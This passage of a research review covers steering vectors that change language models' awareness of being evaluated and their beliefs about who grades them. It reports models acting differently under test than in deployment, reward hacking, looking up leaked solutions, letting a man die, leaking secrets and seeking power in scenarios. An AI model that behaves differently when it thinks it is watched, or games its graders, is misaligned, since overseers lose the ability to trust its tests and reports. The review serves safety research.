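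A vector that suppresses both ideas could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which idea was more common before steering. This may be one reason the results vary so much. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering Qwen3 towards unawareness of being tested doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models and tasks.

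### A model with a planted behaviour

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Tim Hua and colleagues avoided the problem of not knowing the right answer by training a model to behave differently, but harmlessly, in tests and in deployment. They first trained a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters on documents that described it as writing Python type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data each variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment. The documents also taught it to recognise a cue that marks an evaluation. The researchers then used expert iteration, sampling many answers, keeping those that showed the wanted behaviour and training the model on them.

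The steering vector came from the original model, before this training, so it couldn't have picked up a direction for type hints from the planted behaviour. Steering still suppressed the model's awareness of the evaluation and made it write code as if it were deployed, even when the cue was present. Steering also had an effect in a follow-up check where the researchers made the response start with code, which left the model no room to discuss the test first.

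This is the clearest demonstration that a vector can recover hidden behaviour, and it worked even though the weights had changed. However, the planted behaviour was narrower than the researchers intended. *Anton de la Fuente's Shortform* reports that writing the user's messages in the style of system prompts, while leaving the evaluation cue in place, reduced the rate of the evaluation behaviour to 29%, close to the 26% seen in deployment. Hua independently found qualitatively the same effect. Since the format of a message can suppress the behaviour, its absence doesn't always mean that the model has stopped recognising the test.

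A habit of writing type hints is also easier to uncover than a disposition that reinforcement learning has tied to many kinds of task. The experiment shows that the method can work when the difference between tests and deployment is simple and recent.

### The same direction before and after reinforcement learning

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tracked evaluation awareness across the training stages of Olmo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues' study, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer, they averaged the difference in activations between the paired prompts and used the resulting direction both as a probe and as a steering vector.

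Across six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe separated ordinary conversations from benchmark questions reasonably well at its best layer, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But it hardly predicted which replies would mention an evaluation. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and these mentions never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, about the same as for random directions.

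The models seldom mentioned evaluation. The table shows the percentage of Olmo's 3,000 replies at each stage in which a judge model detected at least a weak sign of it.

| Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

The direction barely changed after the first of these stages. The cosine was at least 0.998 between any two of the three later versions. It was only 0.72 between the base model and the later versions in the smaller model, and 0.83 in the larger. A vector made before the reasoning stage would therefore be almost identical to one made after it.

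The response to steering grew at each successive stage and became concentrated in fewer layers. This is more encouraging than *AntiPaSTO*'s mixed results on the same model family. Part of the growth may come from how Heidari and colleagues measured it, since a model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to mention a test.

The experiment also worked mainly towards evaluation, the direction that safety testers don't need. Steering that way raised the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by about 0.7 in the final 7-billion-parameter model and about 0.2 in the final 32-billion-parameter one. Steering towards deployment couldn't reduce the score much, because it was already close to zero. The added vectors were also large, as long as the average activation at the strongest setting, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty replies.

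### Who grades the answer

A policy trained by reinforcement learning might also learn to distinguish between kinds of grader. If shortcuts are rewarded only in RLVR, where a program checks the answers, the policy could come to behave worse whenever it predicts that a program will grade it.

In 2026 researchers tested this idea by steering Qwen3.6-27B. They wrote 270 pairs of prompts, each prompt containing a task and a note about how the answer would be checked. In each pair, one note said a script would compare the answer with the correct one, and the other said a person would rate how good it was. The researchers averaged the differences between the paired prompts' activations just before the model began to answer, then added the result at layer 36 for every token. Below, positive steering means towards the script and negative means towards the person.

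The vector affected much more than how the model answered test questions. In two scenarios where an agent can let a man die or leak company secrets, positive steering made the harmful action more common and negative steering made it less common. In a third scenario, about blackmail, positive steering slightly improved the model's behaviour. On a test of common misconceptions, the positively steered model more often gave false answers that contradicted its own knowledge, sometimes reasoning that a trivia test would count the popular mistake as correct.

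The pattern was similar in real coding tasks, where the researchers had accidentally left the solutions in the project's history. The model looked for the solutions in 6 of 100 attempts with negative steering, 11 without steering and 15 with positive steering. These numbers are small, but they follow the expected order. The share of tasks solved didn't differ significantly between negative and positive steering.

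Results in text adventures were more mixed. Positive steering made the model seek more power and cause more physical harm, but deceive and manipulate less. If steering had made the model more villainous in general, all four should have increased. When a vampire attacked, the positively steered model chose to shoot it, explaining that this is usually the safest choice in text adventures. This supports one reader's objection that a task graded by a script may simply look like a game with no real stakes.

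### Separating the grader from the grading rule

The two notes differ in more than the grader. The script rewards correctness and the person rewards overall quality. An outside researcher separated these by writing all four combinations. With M and H for machine and human, and C and Q for correctness and quality, the two directions are

grader = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]/2,

rule = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]/2.

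The two directions sum to MC − HQ, the original vector. The researcher removed their overlap, then steered with each remainder, a rebuilt version of the original and a random vector of the same length. Each pair of figures below gives the results for strong negative and strong positive steering, in that order. The reward-hacking gap measures how far the model favours the stated scoring rule over a good answer.

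| Vector | Lets the man die | Leaks secrets | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% → 84% | 34% → 92% | 5 → 32 |
| Grader only | 32% → 74% | 82% → 90% | 8 → 30 |
| Rule only | 22% → 92% | 38% → 92% | 11 → 16 |
| Random | 54% → 36% | 94% → 48% | 17 → 14 |

The reward-hacking column is the best evidence that the model has a steerable variable for who judges it. The grader direction alone accounts for most of the change in reward hacking, while the rule direction accounts for little and the random vector for almost none.

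For leaking secrets, the rule matters much more than the grader, and the random vector has nearly as large an effect as the original, in the opposite direction. The rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 runs for each. With that many runs, a fall from 94% to 48% would be far too large to attribute to chance. As with the bookshelf vector on GLM-5, a direction with no relevant meaning can change whether an agent does something harmful. Only one random vector was tested, so it's unclear how typical this is.

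The two parts of the original vector also had opposite effects on the personality score for wanting power. The unsteered model scored 19 out of 100. Strong positive steering raised this to 33 with the original vector and 42 with the grader direction, but lowered it to 13 with the rule direction. The random vector gave 24. An operator who used the original vector would therefore get a mixture of both effects.

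The original researchers also compared prompts that mentioned a human grader with prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering towards the human grader again reduced harmful actions in the agent scenarios. Steering away from it didn't increase them, so the earlier increase seems to depend on the idea of an automated grader. As with the maze agent, a vector that works in one direction may not work in the other.

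The researchers favour the explanation that the model has different personas for different contexts, with a more ruthless one for automatically graded tasks. A model that was only guessing what the grader would reward should have no reason to let someone die. One of the researchers thinks a collection of learned habits is more likely than deliberate reasoning about the grader. The experiment doesn't show where the habits came from, because all the results come from one finished model. The model could have learned to associate "human" with "thoughtful" while learning to predict human text, where the two often go together.

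### Whether more training makes the grader matter more

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough.

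If this is right, heavy reinforcement learning could make a policy easier to steer in one respect, because one vector could target a single strategy used across many tasks, whereas separate habits might each need their own vector. Steering that strategy badly would also do more harm, since an error would affect every task that depends on it.

Direct evidence on whether such a strategy appears is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different points in one training run and taught them that their grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and didn't find the effect.

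Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too narrow a kind, for its grader to matter. If so, the open models that are easiest to study may lack the variable that testers most need to control in frontier systems. A direct test would make the automated-grading vector and a large set of unrelated control vectors at many points in one long training run, then measure whether the grading vector's effect grows faster than the effects of the controls.
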